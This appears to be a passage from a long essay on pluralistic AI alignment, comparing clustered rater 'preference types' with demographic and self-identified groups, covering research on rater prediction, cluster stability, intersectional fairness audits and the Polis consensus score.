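They measured the usefulness of a profile, or any other description of a rater, by how much it reduced the decoder's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the decoder assigned to the rater's actual answer. On OpinionQA, the loss was 0.987 without any information about the respondents, which corresponds to a typical p of 37%. With eleven demographic facts about each person, the loss fell to 0.859, or a typical p of 42%. Those facts therefore supplied 0.128 nats of usable information (a nat is the unit of information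 based on natural logarithms).

To form groups, Sorensen and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. They drew 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. The decoder worked out how probable each profile made every answer to every question.
3. For each training rater, the algorithm added up the loss under each profile, using the ratings set aside for this purpose.
4. Starting with the requested number of profiles, it replaced them one at a time with whichever candidate most reduced the total loss, given that each rater goes to the profile that fits them best. It stopped when no replacement helped.
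5. It placed each new rater by the same rule, using some of that rater's own ratings. The researchers then tested how well the cluster predicted the rest.

Each cluster's description comes from a profile that the encoder wrote about one rater. The other raters are in the cluster because the same description also predicted their ratings.

The table shows the usable information, in nats, for the three large datasets that include demographics. The last row is the benchmark, where the decoder received up to 32 of the rater's own ratings (16 on DICES) and no group information.

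| Information about the rater | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Best single demographic | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
| Two clusters | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.064 |
| Four clusters | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Eight clusters | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Rater's own ratings | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

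The DICES results are the best evidence for inferred types. Sorting raters into two clusters kept 60% of the information in their individual ratings, while five demographic traits together supplied almost none. On hate speech, two clusters did not help, but four did better than any single demographic trait.

On OpinionQA, two clusters kept 51% of the information according to the paper's main text, or 56% according to its appendix. One question about political ideology did slightly better, though the comparison is a little uneven because that question offered more than two answers. Four clusters beat the ideology question, but all the demographics together beat eight clusters.

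The clusters also largely matched how people described their own politics. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and the other mostly of liberals. People claim the label "conservative" and organise under it, so this result supports using self-identified groups at least as much as inferred ones. Sex, race, income, education and region each supplied 0.004 nats or less. "Demographics" can mean both declared affiliations and the traits a census records, but on political questions the affiliations were far more useful than most of the census traits.

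### Are the DICES clusters kinds of people?

In the four-cluster version on DICES, the clusters were spread almost evenly across every demographic group, so no census category could have replaced them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters may fall into a very small number of "modes". The descriptions of the two-cluster version make this less clear. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm", yet both put people's intentions ahead of the effects of their words. One also includes "Inconsistency in application of criteria", which few people would claim as a value. The two clusters seem to differ mainly in how readily raters call something toxic.

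A smooth scale of sensitivity could produce similar results. If a trait follows a bell curve, cutting it in half and treating everyone as average for their half keeps 64% of the variance. The best division into four parts keeps 88%, and into eight, 97%. The DICES clusters kept 60%, 88% and 93% of the usable information. Variance and usable information are different measures, but the figures are close enough to suggest that the clusters may be sections of a single scale, like "short" and "tall".

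The profiles also depend on which language model writes them. On DICES, profiles by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved the decoder's predictions, but profiles by two smaller models made the predictions worse than they were with no information. If a developer used a different model to write the profiles, the same person's values could be described differently.

A few of a person's own ratings often predict their preferences as well as a long demographic form does. On OpinionQA, eight answers provided 0.117 nats of information and sixteen provided 0.143, so about a dozen answers were as informative as the eleven demographic facts. On DICES, a single rating was more informative than all five demographic facts.

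### The ecological fallacy

Earlier researchers doubted that demographic groups could predict individual ratings. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white raters may label African-American English as toxic more often than other raters do on average, even though some white raters do not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps a model that already learns from individuals. They used 111,780 toxicity judgements by 5,002 US raters. Their baseline model had a shared component that processed each comment and a separate layer for each rater, trained on that rater's judgements. They then added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. Extra layers can improve a model just by making it bigger,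 so they also trained a version with raters randomly reassigned to groups of the same sizes.

The researchers found no significant gain from grouping people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average score. Predictions of women's judgements averaged 62.23 in the baseline, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and toxic and non-toxic judgements count equally. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63.

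This test made it hard for demographic groups to improve predictions, because the model had already learned how each person rated, so knowing their age or sex could add little. The study also tried only one attribute at a time and used a broad notion of toxicity instead of matching comments to the groups they attacked.

The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), addressed the first two of these limits. It combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a conversation with an AI system was safe. The researchers trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, then added the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

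When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, the four attributes helped somewhat. The rater's ID number helped much more, and adding the attributes to it made no substantial difference. When the raters were also new, the attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone. This was puzzling, because a model that had learned how older women tend to rate should be able to use that to predict the ratings of an older woman who wasn't in its training data.

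Orlikowski and colleagues found an explanation by separating raters whose combination of attributes was unique from those with a common combination. Predictions improved consistently only for the unique raters. If a dataset contains just one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does, so the model learns how she rates but almost nothing about Hispanic women in general.

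Inferred types also have a limit, since an algorithm can't assign new raters to a type before they have rated anything. A developer who wants to serve people outside the rater pool must either collect some of their choices or use another source of information.

The evidence is mixed. Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein found in 2023 that adding demographic information to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding rater ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets or model designs may explain the conflict with their own findings, but the question remains unsettled. The 2023 ecological-fallacy study cites earlier work in which LGBTQ raters tended to find attacks on LGBTQ people more toxic than other raters did, so a rater's group may matter most when the text is about that group.

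### When demographic differences matter

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied this kind of text. They showed each of 1,000 online workers 20 pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that had nearly the same wording but referred to different groups, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the "average American" would say. The pairs came from a set of 1,500 that the researchers chose because they had divided people in an earlier study.

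People's own views differed by age, politics and education. Workers aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds than younger workers of accepting different treatment for the two comments. (This follows the paper's table of results; its discussion reverses the direction.) Political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats, and people whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree. The abstract also mentions race and LGBTQ+ identity, but these had significant effects only on guesses about the average American.

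An odds ratio of 0.85 is a small effect when predicting one person's view. If 50% of younger people accept different treatment, about 46% of older people do. If the two age groups are equally large, guessing that each person rejects different treatment will be right 52% of the time. Knowing a person's age doesn't improve on this, because rejection is still the best guess for older people and either guess is right half the time for younger people. Age would supply about 0.0008 nats on the measure that Sorensen and colleagues used. But with a million people in each age group, about 40,000 more younger people than older people would accept different treatment.

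Groups can therefore differ on average even though knowing someone's group barely helps to predict what they will say. Developers can ignore an average difference of this size when personalising answers, but not when checking whether a system repeatedly sides with younger people.

Lerner and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on each group's labels. They had to use the guesses about the average American because the earlier dataset contained too few personal opinions. Training on a group's own labels gave no reliable advantage in predicting that group's labels, so the results did not show that each group needs its own model. On women's labels, the classifier trained on women scored 62.0% and the one trained on men scored 62.7%. On non-white workers' labels, the classifier trained on non-white workers scored 55.6% and the one trained on white workers scored 58.4%. Guessing would have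 scored 50%. The classifiers did differ in overall performance.

Next, the researchers combined the classifiers by vote, giving each demographic category an equal vote. This did significantly better than a single classifier for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and was never significantly worse. They think equal votes may help because some groups supply far more labels than others. But the gain could also come from combining models, which often improves predictions whatever data each was trained on. Randomised groups like those in the 2023 ecological-fallacy study would have been a useful control. If a vote among classifiers trained on random groups had done equally well, demographics would not explain the gain.

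Demographic groups look more useful for estimating the opinions of a whole population. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how a country's people would answer a survey question. The method defines groups by combining age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a language model judges relevant. Language models then write several perspectives for each group and predict how a person with each perspective would answer. The method averages the predicted answers within each group and then across groups.

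They tested this on 28,763 combinations of country and question. The predicted percentages were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real ones than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on writing from different communities. Removing the demographic information usually made the predictions worse. On the broader of their two test sets, though, limiting each group to one perspective hurt the predictions more. The best results thus came from using demographic groups without assuming that their members agree.

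This is good evidence that demographic structure contains information about populations, but Wu and colleagues did not compare demographic groups with preference types, and their method makes no predictions about individuals. The groups are also assigned rather than self-identified. A language model generates the perspectives and removes combinations of attributes it labels implausible, which Wu and colleagues admit could exclude real minorities. They say the estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the communities concerned.

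A model can also estimate answers to single questions well but miss how those answers are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of models steered towards ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, with people's answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model trained on posts from online forums for each group matched the answers to single questions better than one that was only told to answer as a member of the group. Neither fully reproduced how answers to different questions correlate across groups. For example, a model could correctly estimate support for each of two policies but miss that groups which favour one tend to oppose the other.

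Preference types have an advantage here because clustering is designed to find choices that go together. If a dataset covers both policies, a cluster can capture the connection between them, even if researchers have no theory of what conservatives or Germans believe. This isn't possible if the dataset covers only one of the policies.

### A simulation with built-in groups

Evidence for inferred types also comes from simulations, where researchers know the correct grouping because they created it. Gopinadh and colleagues programmed their 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

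A single reward model predicted the choices of one cluster of people with 56.2% accuracy, but its accuracy for the other two was only 41.2% and 40.3%, worse than chance. Training a separate reward model for each cluster raised the three scores to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. These results suggest that averaging incompatible preferences can produce a reward model that predicts almost no one's choices well.

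The paper's explanation for the gap is less convincing. It calls the best-served group the majority and the others minorities, and says that averaging lets majorities dominate, but the programmed groups were all the same size. Unless the labels refer to clusters of unequal size, and the paper doesn't give cluster sizes, something other than group size must have caused the gap. Chance may explain part of it, because the test set contained only 15 raters, about five per group. With some 16 comparisons from each rater, a group's score could easily be off by five percentage points.

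The experiment's setup also favored clustering, because the algorithm received the average length of the answers each rater preferred, the main property the researchers had used to create the groups. It still recovered the groups only in part, with an agreement score of 0.443.

As with the planted groups in the MaxMin-RLHF tests, recovering groups that researchers built in doesn't show that real raters form any. Improved accuracy wouldn't show it either. If the preferred lengths of 60 raters had instead been spread evenly from 20 to 90 words, an algorithm set to produce three clusters would still have produced them. Three reward models might still have beaten one, because each would have had a narrower range to cover. A simulation with no groups would have shown how much of the gain to expect from the narrower ranges alone.

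### What prediction can establish

Comparisons on real data have a different weakness. Researchers build clusters from people's choices and then judge them by how well they predict choices. Sorensen and colleagues guarded against the crudest version of this problem by testing on new raters and on ratings that the clustering hadn't used. But the algorithm still used each new rater's earlier answers to similar questions to assign them to a cluster, while the predictions based on demographic groups didn't use those answers. Earlier answers will usually predict later ones better than demographics do, even if demographics are important in shaping people's preferences.

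We can partly correct for this by measuring what demographics add once the decoder has a profile based on a rater's choices. On OpinionQA, the profile alone supplied 0.117 nats, and adding demographics raised this to 0.158, as much as 32 of the person's own answers supplied. On hate speech and DICES, demographics added nothing to the profile. So past choices can replace demographic facts on toxicity, at least for prediction, but not on politics.

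A more demanding test would take clusters from one task and use them on another. A developer could group people by their toxicity ratings, then test whether those groups predict what people want from medical advice better than self-identified groups, which aren't fitted to either task. If the inferred types still predicted better, they would look much more like lasting features of people and less like summaries of one dataset. Researchers could also ask the members of a cluster whether its description fits them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that future work ask people how well represented they feel by their profiles.

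Even if one kind of group predicted ratings best in every such test, that would not explain why anyone owes it fairness. In all three datasets in the table, a rater's own ratings predicted more than any number of clusters did. If predictive power decided whom training should be fair to, the answer would be individuals, and preference types would be at most a convenient approximation. And if the time of day predicted ratings better than values or religion did, no one would think that training had to be fair to evening raters as a group.

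Better prediction gives developers a reason to use preference types when they want a system to be responsive. If they identify a cluster of people who find a joke hurtful when others don't, the system can take more care with those people, who benefit even if they don't know about the cluster. But whether people are entitled to a representative doesn't depend on how easy their preferences are to predict.

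A group can predict preferences poorly and still identify who is at risk. Among the ten raters, the dietary advice endangers the four members of group B, whose medical condition doesn't help predict any rating. Membership of group A or B provides only 0.004 nats of information about which style someone prefers, while preference type provides 0.611, which is all there is to know. A test of prediction would therefore make the identity groups look worthless.

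## How stable inferred groups are

A preference type can predict ratings well and still make a poor constituency, because a delegate needs roughly the same constituents from month to month. The algorithm may assign a rater to a different type if it starts from a different guess, if the developer asks for a different number of types, or if the questions or the rater's preferences change.

Some of these causes are more troubling than others. When people change their minds, their inferred groups should change too. Different questions can also reasonably produce different groups, since people who agree about taxes may disagree about abortion. But a type that exists only for one set of questions can only support claims about those questions. Changes caused by starting guesses and settings are harder to defend, because a rater can lose protection when nothing about them has changed, and nobody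 could give them a reason for it.

### Different runs of the algorithm

Most clustering algorithms start from a guess and improve it until no further step helps. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use one to find hidden groups for whom a prediction model makes large errors. They note that it may miss the best solution and that the result may depend on the starting guess.

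Suppose four raters cover every combination of two tastes, short or long answers and formal or casual ones. An algorithm looking for two types can group them by length or by formality. Both groupings fit equally well, so the result depends on the algorithm's starting guess. If it groups them by length, maximin makes the system give short answers half the time. But each type then contains one rater who likes formal answers and one who likes casual ones, so formality doesn't affect either type's average. The system could be formal every time, and maximin would not count the loss to the two casual raters. If a different starting guess led the algorithm to group by formality, maximin would protect those raters but ignore length.

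Real data is rarely so evenly balanced, and a bad initial grouping probably does less harm where distinct groups exist. Liu and colleagues simulated 8,000 people in four built-in groups and started their method with half of them randomly placed in the wrong group. Over 100 repetitions, the method still estimated the groups' patterns better than a single model fitted to everyone, and made smaller errors for the worst-served group.

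Developers can check how stable the groups are by running the algorithm a hundred times and counting how often it puts each pair of raters in the same group. If it keeps grouping a rater with different people, telling that rater "you are in type 2" would be misleading.

### Two, three or four clusters

Choosing the number of types involves more judgement, as a study from August 2026 illustrates. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, grouped people who had labelled tweets as sexist or not, and trained a language model to imitate each group. The data covered 348 raters of English tweets and 390 raters of Spanish ones, with six people judging each tweet. The algorithm received three facts about each rater:

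- the yes rate, or the share of tweets the rater called sexist
- how often the rater agreed with the majority of the six
- the entropy of the rater's answers, which is highest when someone says yes and no equally often.

The researchers used the silhouette score to compare different numbers of clusters. A rater's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is their average distance from the other members of their cluster and b is their average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the rater clearly belongs to their cluster, and a score near 0 means they are about equally close to both.

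The English raters had the highest average score, 0.43, with three clusters. These contained 75, 224 and 49 people, with average yes rates of 22%, 44% and 64%. The Spanish raters did not cluster as clearly.

| Spanish raters | Two clusters | Three clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.465 | 0.349 | 0.355 |
| Average distance of a rater's yes rate from the cluster's | 9.9 points | 5.9 points | 6.7 points |
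| Smallest gap between neighbouring clusters' yes rates | 18.8 points | 20.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Share of raters in the smallest cluster | 19% | 17% | 14% |

The silhouette score was highest for two clusters, but one of them contained people who had said yes to between 7% and 89% of tweets. Three and four clusters scored almost the same. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three because that separated people by how often they said yes and matched the English design.

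That is a sensible choice for someone who wants three models that behave differently, but it follows from how the researchers planned to use the clusters. A developer who applied maximin to the two-cluster version would average the wishes of people who see sexism almost everywhere with those of people who hardly see it at all. The three-cluster version would compare more of these wishes with each other instead of averaging them. Nothing the Spanish raters said settles which comparison is fair.

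The odd two-cluster result arose because neither entropy nor agreement with the majority shows which way a person leans. For example, someone who says yes to 20% of tweets has the same entropy as someone who says yes to 80%. When the researchers removed the yes rate and clustered on entropy and majority agreement alone, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters in both languages, and it rose to 0.499 for English and 0.598 for Spanish. These highest-scoring clusters mixed people with opposite leanings. With three clusters, the new English groups still resembled the old ones, with an agreement score of 0.711 out of a possible 1. The Spanish score was 0.142, so leaving out the yes rate reassigned a large share of the raters.

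### Viewpoints or a readiness to say yes

Two people can call the same share of tweets sexist but disagree about which ones are sexist. One may object to insults and the other to jokes about housework. Broockman (2015), in *Public Opinion and Political Representation*, describes the same problem with scores that place voters on a scale from liberal to conservative. In his example, five voters each take the liberal side on three issues out of five, so all of them score 0.6. But they choose different issues, and two of them agree on only one. A clustering algorithm given only the scores would treat all five voters as one type.

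The sexism clusters rest on summaries of this kind. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that entropy only measures how far the yes rate is from 50%. Their three facts therefore amount to two, how often someone says yes and how often they side with the majority, and neither shows what the person objects to.

The yes rate also partly reflects which tweets a rater saw. The English raters worked in 58 groups of six, and each group labelled its own batch of about 57 tweets. If 40% of all tweets were sexist and the organisers dealt them out at random, the share in a batch could easily range from 27% to 53%. In one English group, all six raters were in the low-yes cluster. If cluster membership had nothing to do with the batches, the chance of this in at least one of the 58 groups would be roughly 1 in 170. The six may have received a mild batch, in which case some of them would have been in another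 cluster if they had labelled a different one.

A readiness to say yes can still matter, because a platform deciding how strict to be should know that some people want much more removed than others do. But if the clusters reflect that readiness, they are sections of a scale, as the toxicity clusters in the value-profile study may be, and a developer could divide the scale anywhere. The clusters also don't represent the people whom sexism targets. Men and women were close to evenly balanced in every English cluster, so a rule that is fair to the three clusters gives women no particular protection.

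The models that represented the clusters also didn't always match them. At first, each model's yes rate was close to its cluster's. The researchers then trained each model further on its own cluster's side of every disagreement. Afterward, the low-yes model labeled only 1.5% of tweets sexist, compared with its cluster's average of 21.5%, and the high-yes model labeled 95.3% sexist, compared with 63.5% for its cluster. No English rater was as extreme as either model. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed to the training data brought the models' rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

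The low-yes cluster also had few raters per tweet, which left little of a group view to be faithful to. It had at least one rater on 228 of the 342 English test tweets, but exactly one on 171 of those, so its "majority view" of those 171 was one person's opinion.

### One dissenter among seven

A perfectly stable cluster can still hide a member's disagreement. Suppose seven raters agree on nine of ten yes-or-no questions. The tenth asks whether an answer about a religious festival is acceptable. Six say yes, and the seventh, the only one who belongs to that religion, says no. Everyone else in the dataset disagrees with these seven on most questions, so the algorithm puts all seven in one cluster. A developer who reads the cluster's summary sees 86% approval of the answer about the festival.

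Adding one more cluster probably won't reveal the dissent. K-means, the algorithm used in the sexism study, is designed to minimise the total squared distance between each person's answers and their cluster's average. Giving the seventh person a separate cluster would reduce that total by 6/7, or 0.86. Suppose another cluster of seven divides four to three over whether answers should have headings. Splitting that cluster would reduce the total by 12/7, or 1.71. The algorithm would therefore create a type for people who dislike headings before it separated the one person with first-hand knowledge of the festival.

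The seven would stay together through new starting guesses and repeated sampling, the check Wu and Bodhwani recommend. A different set of questions would separate the dissenter. If five of the ten questions had concerned the festival, and the seventh person had disagreed with the others on all five, giving that person a separate cluster would reduce the total by 4.3 and would come before the split over headings. Some sensitivity to questions is useful because it can reveal a disagreement that the original list gave people little chance to express. The worry is that whoever writes the list decides, perhaps unknowingly, which disagreements are large enough to count as types.

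A form that asked about religion would show that the only member of the community in question had rejected the answer. One person is weak evidence about a religion, but a good reason to ask other members. Identity groups also hide dissent, as group A hid the two raters who liked style 2. A developer who looks at the answers question by question, and checks what the people concerned said, can catch some of these cases without choosing one grouping.

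### When a few choices can reveal a type

Sometimes a population does divide into types, but the data contains no trace of them. Suppose half of a population picks X over Y nine times in ten, and the other half picks it one time in ten. If each person answers once, X wins about half the comparisons. The same would happen if everyone chose by tossing a coin, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

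Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use this symmetry in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that one comparison of two answers from each person can't identify the types, even with infinitely many people. If half the people hold one set of preferences and half hold the exact opposite, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those preferences are.

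Offering raters three answers instead of two can be enough to reveal that their preferences differ. Suppose half the raters give short, medium and long answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every comparison between two lengths still splits evenly. But when raters choose among all three, the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 12% will pick the medium answer, whereas a third would if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that generalises this. If each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and the options vary enough, the distribution of preferences becomes identifiable as the number of people grows without limit.

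A developer can know which types exist without knowing who belongs to each. In the example, a person who picked the medium answer is equally likely to be of either type. The developer could still run maximin with the two types' preferences, but couldn't tell that person which type's delegate to vote for.

Most methods for finding types use several comparisons from each rater, so they need a record of who gave which answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that without this record, no estimator that fits a model by minimising its total error over the data can reliably recover how much user types differ.

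*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same person the same question twice is especially informative. If half the population picks an answer nine times in ten and the other half picks it one time in ten, two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, but a person disagrees with their own earlier answer only 18% of the time. If everyone answers by tossing a coin, both figures are 50%. The gap between them measures how much of the disagreement lasts.

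Saravanan and colleagues add a third explanation for a divided vote, which is that some people would have answered "neither" if the form had let them. If 70% pick X, as many as 60% of the population might have no preference and be choosing at random. Only a "neither" option shows how many people have no preference. In tests on artificial data, a developer needed both the repeated questions and the extra option to tell whether to average the conflicting answers, personalise the model's answers or ask people for more information. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, making their preferences look steadier than they are.

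Even repeated answers may not show how many types there are. In one hypothetical population, half the people pick X 80% of the time and the other half pick Y 80% of the time. In another, 18% always pick X, 18% always pick Y, and the remaining 64% choose between them at random with equal probability. If each person answers twice, the two answers match 68% of the time in both populations. If each person answers three times, all three match 52% of the time in both. A difference first appears with four answers, and it is small: all four match 41% of the time in the first population and 44% in the second. A developer who collected fewer than four answers per person to this question would have no evidence about whether there are two types or three.

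It is easier to tell which type a person belongs to when the types differ sharply. Suppose two equally common types prefer opposite answers, and a developer who already knows those preferences assigns each rater to the type that matches most of their choices. If raters choose their type's preferred answer 80% of the time, one comparison misplaces 20% of them, five misplace 6% and nine misplace 2%. If they choose it only 60% of the time, nine comparisons still misplace 27% and twenty-five misplace 15%. Types can therefore be recovered from a few comparisons per rater when they are few, distinct and consistent, as they were among the simulated raters in the MaxMin-RLHF tests.

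### Measuring fairness against an estimated group

Errors of this size affect any later measure of fairness. Suppose two equally large groups approve of a system at rates of 80% and 40%. If an algorithm sorts 75% of each group correctly, the approval rates in the estimated groups are 70% and 50%, half the true gap. If it sorts people at random, the measured gap disappears and the system looks perfectly fair.

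*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) deals with cases where a developer doesn't know people's race or another sensitive attribute. Its method infers likely group membership from other data and then limits how far predictions depend on it. Lin and Booth try several candidates for the data to infer it from and, when the outcome is yes or no, may choose the one whose estimated groups have the smallest gap in average outcomes. They describe this as emphasising fairness, but a small gap can also mean that the estimate is poor, so a developer who followed the rule could choose the grouping that hides the most inequality.

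Chidambaram and colleagues face a similar difficulty. Their training method minimises the largest regret of any type, where regret is how much worse the type does than it would with a system made for it alone. At this stage they assume that the clustering has identified the types correctly, and they treat the number of types as a setting to tune. However, they give each rater a probability of belonging to each type instead of assigning them to one, so a rater on the border between two types counts partly towards both.

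Liu and colleagues use an algorithm that learns its own groups, but they check its results on groups they define separately. This is a useful precaution because a system could otherwise pass merely by treating its own clusters equally. Liu and colleagues also warn that small errors for the worst-served group don't guarantee other kinds of fairness, such as predictions that are independent of a sensitive attribute.

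### Attitude types over twenty years

Surveys can cover longer periods than rating tasks. In *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014) looked for types in US election survey data from 1984 to 2004, grouping respondents by how their opinions on different issues were related. This method puts a person who supports gay rights but opposes redistribution in the same group as someone who opposes gay rights but supports redistribution, because both support one and oppose the other.

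They found the same three groups throughout the period. Ideologues are consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Alternatives are liberal on moral issues and conservative on economic ones, or the other way round. Agnostics' opinions are only weakly connected to one another. In 2004, each group made up between 27% and 40% of respondents. But the views within the groups changed over the period, as ideologues grew more consistent and alternatives' moral and economic positions moved further apart.

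This is the best evidence here that inferred types can last and can arise from people's circumstances. High earners with weak religious commitments and low-income believers were especially common among the alternatives, and Baldassarri and Goldberg argue that neither party's programme suited such voters. These voters may well share a grievance about representation that no census category captures.

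But the survey drew a new sample each time, so it shows only that the three patterns lasted. The same voter could have been an ideologue in 1984 and an agnostic in 1992. Newman's worry about sets that change with their members therefore remains, as does the problem of holding a delegate to account. The groups would also make strange constituencies. Baldassarri and Goldberg say that the conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh and the liberal broadcaster Jon Stewart share a belief system, but a reward model fitted to both would satisfy neither, because they opposed each other on almost everything.

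Researchers can also track these types over time only if surveys keep asking comparable questions. Baldassarri and Goldberg couldn't extend their analysis to 2008 because the survey had changed too much.

### Identity groups under the same tests

Self-identified groups avoid the first problem, because whether someone calls herself a Catholic doesn't depend on a starting guess. It also doesn't depend on which chatbot replies she has rated. Whoever writes the form still chooses the number of groups by deciding how finely to divide the categories.

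Identities also change as people convert, emigrate, or come to describe their gender differently, so a panel of Catholics will lose some of its constituents over the years. But a person who leaves a religion normally knows it and can tell the panel why, while a rater whom the algorithm moves from type 1 to type 2 doesn't know that it happened or why.

Developers have a harder time measuring how identity groups fare. A system may serve women and ethnic minorities well on average and still fail women from one minority, so auditors want to check combinations of attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show how quickly these combinations multiply. Three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups. If 10,000 raters were spread evenly across them, each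 group would have fewer than four people. If a group has one member and the system makes one prediction, its measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is very informative.

One response is to give small groups less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a proposal by Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's gap in accuracy by its share of the population. If the system is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. With a tolerance of 0.01, groups below 1% have essentially no protection, however badly the system treats them. Gathering more data on the group can make the system look less fair, because it raises the group's weight. The population-weighted power mean has the same weakness in a milder form. At p = 1/2, a group of 1% can fall from a utility of 1 to 0 while the overall score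 drops only from 1 to 0.98.

Himmelreich and colleagues would rather apply one minimum standard to everyone and state the uncertainty openly. They propose two tests. The optimist presumes that the system is fair until the data show that some group's accuracy is below the standard. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair until the data show that every group is above it. With n people and an observed accuracy of m, both allow a margin of

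1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

Suppose the standard is 70% and a group has ten members. If the system gets five of the ten right, the optimist's upper limit is 76%, so the optimist has no grounds for calling the system unfair. If it gets eight right, the pessimist's lower limit is 59%, so it fails the pessimist's test. Any result from five to eight passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With so few people, the choice of presumption matters more than the data. Checking thousands of groups also produces false alarms. If the system exactly met the standard for all 2,592 groups, the optimist's test would wrongly flag about 130 of them, unless the auditor corrected for the number of tests.

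A developer can avoid tiny groups by setting an algorithm to find a few large types, but those types can hide people with unusual problems, like the dissenter among the seven. Setting it to find more types produces tiny groups again. With five clusters, the smallest Spanish cluster in the sexism study held 3% of the raters, or about twelve people.

Members of a small identity group can explain what went wrong even if there are too few of them for a statistical test. For example, ten people who share a nationality and a disability can describe a fault, and a developer can investigate it directly.

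## Deployed opinion-grouping systems and surveys of the public

A rater who only picks one of two answers has no way to explain what is wrong with them. Polis, an online platform that shows participants how their opinions group, lets people write the statements that others vote on. Governments and civic associations in several countries have used it, as has an AI company, so there is some record of how inferred groups work in real decisions.

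### How Polis forms groups

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe the calculations behind Polis. A consultation runs like this:

1. The organisers set a topic and usually supply a few statements. Participants add their own.
2. Each participant sees some of the statements and votes to agree, disagree or pass.
3. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with the average vote on the statement concerned.
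4. Principal component analysis reduces each row to a point on a flat map, where people who voted alike are close together.
5. K-means divides the points into groups, and the silhouette score determines how many there are.
6. Participants see the map, the group they are nearest to, and the statements most typical of each group.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, concedes in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It defends k-means as limited but predictable and easy to interpret.

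The last step lets participants see their group and disagree with it, which raters in MaxMin-RLHF cannot do. Participants can also change the map by writing statements. A blind participant could write that tables are useless with a screen reader, and the votes would show whether others have the same problem.

Polis users can't reply to one another's statements. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) reports two explanations from Colin Megill, one of the founders of Polis. In 2016 he wrote that removing replies produces a matrix, which machines analyse well. In 2022 he said that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting lets all of them take part. Because statements are anonymous and can't be replied to, the members of a group can't use Polis to argue with one another or agree on a spokesperson.

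### A score that gives small groups almost a veto

Polis ranks statements by how well they do in every group. Suppose that R people in group g voted on a statement and A of them agreed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as the product, over all groups, of

(A + 1)/(R + 2).

The added 1 and 2 make a group's estimate one half when none of its members has voted. They have little effect once many members have voted, so the examples below with large groups omit them.

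If 90% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If 99% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40. The sizes of the groups don't enter the formula, so these scores would be the same even if one group had 950 members and the other had 50.

| Statement | Group of 950 | Group of 50 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
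| Second | 99% | 40% | 96% | 0.40 |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Thirty dissenters in the small group are enough to put a statement that 96% of people support below one that 70% support. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

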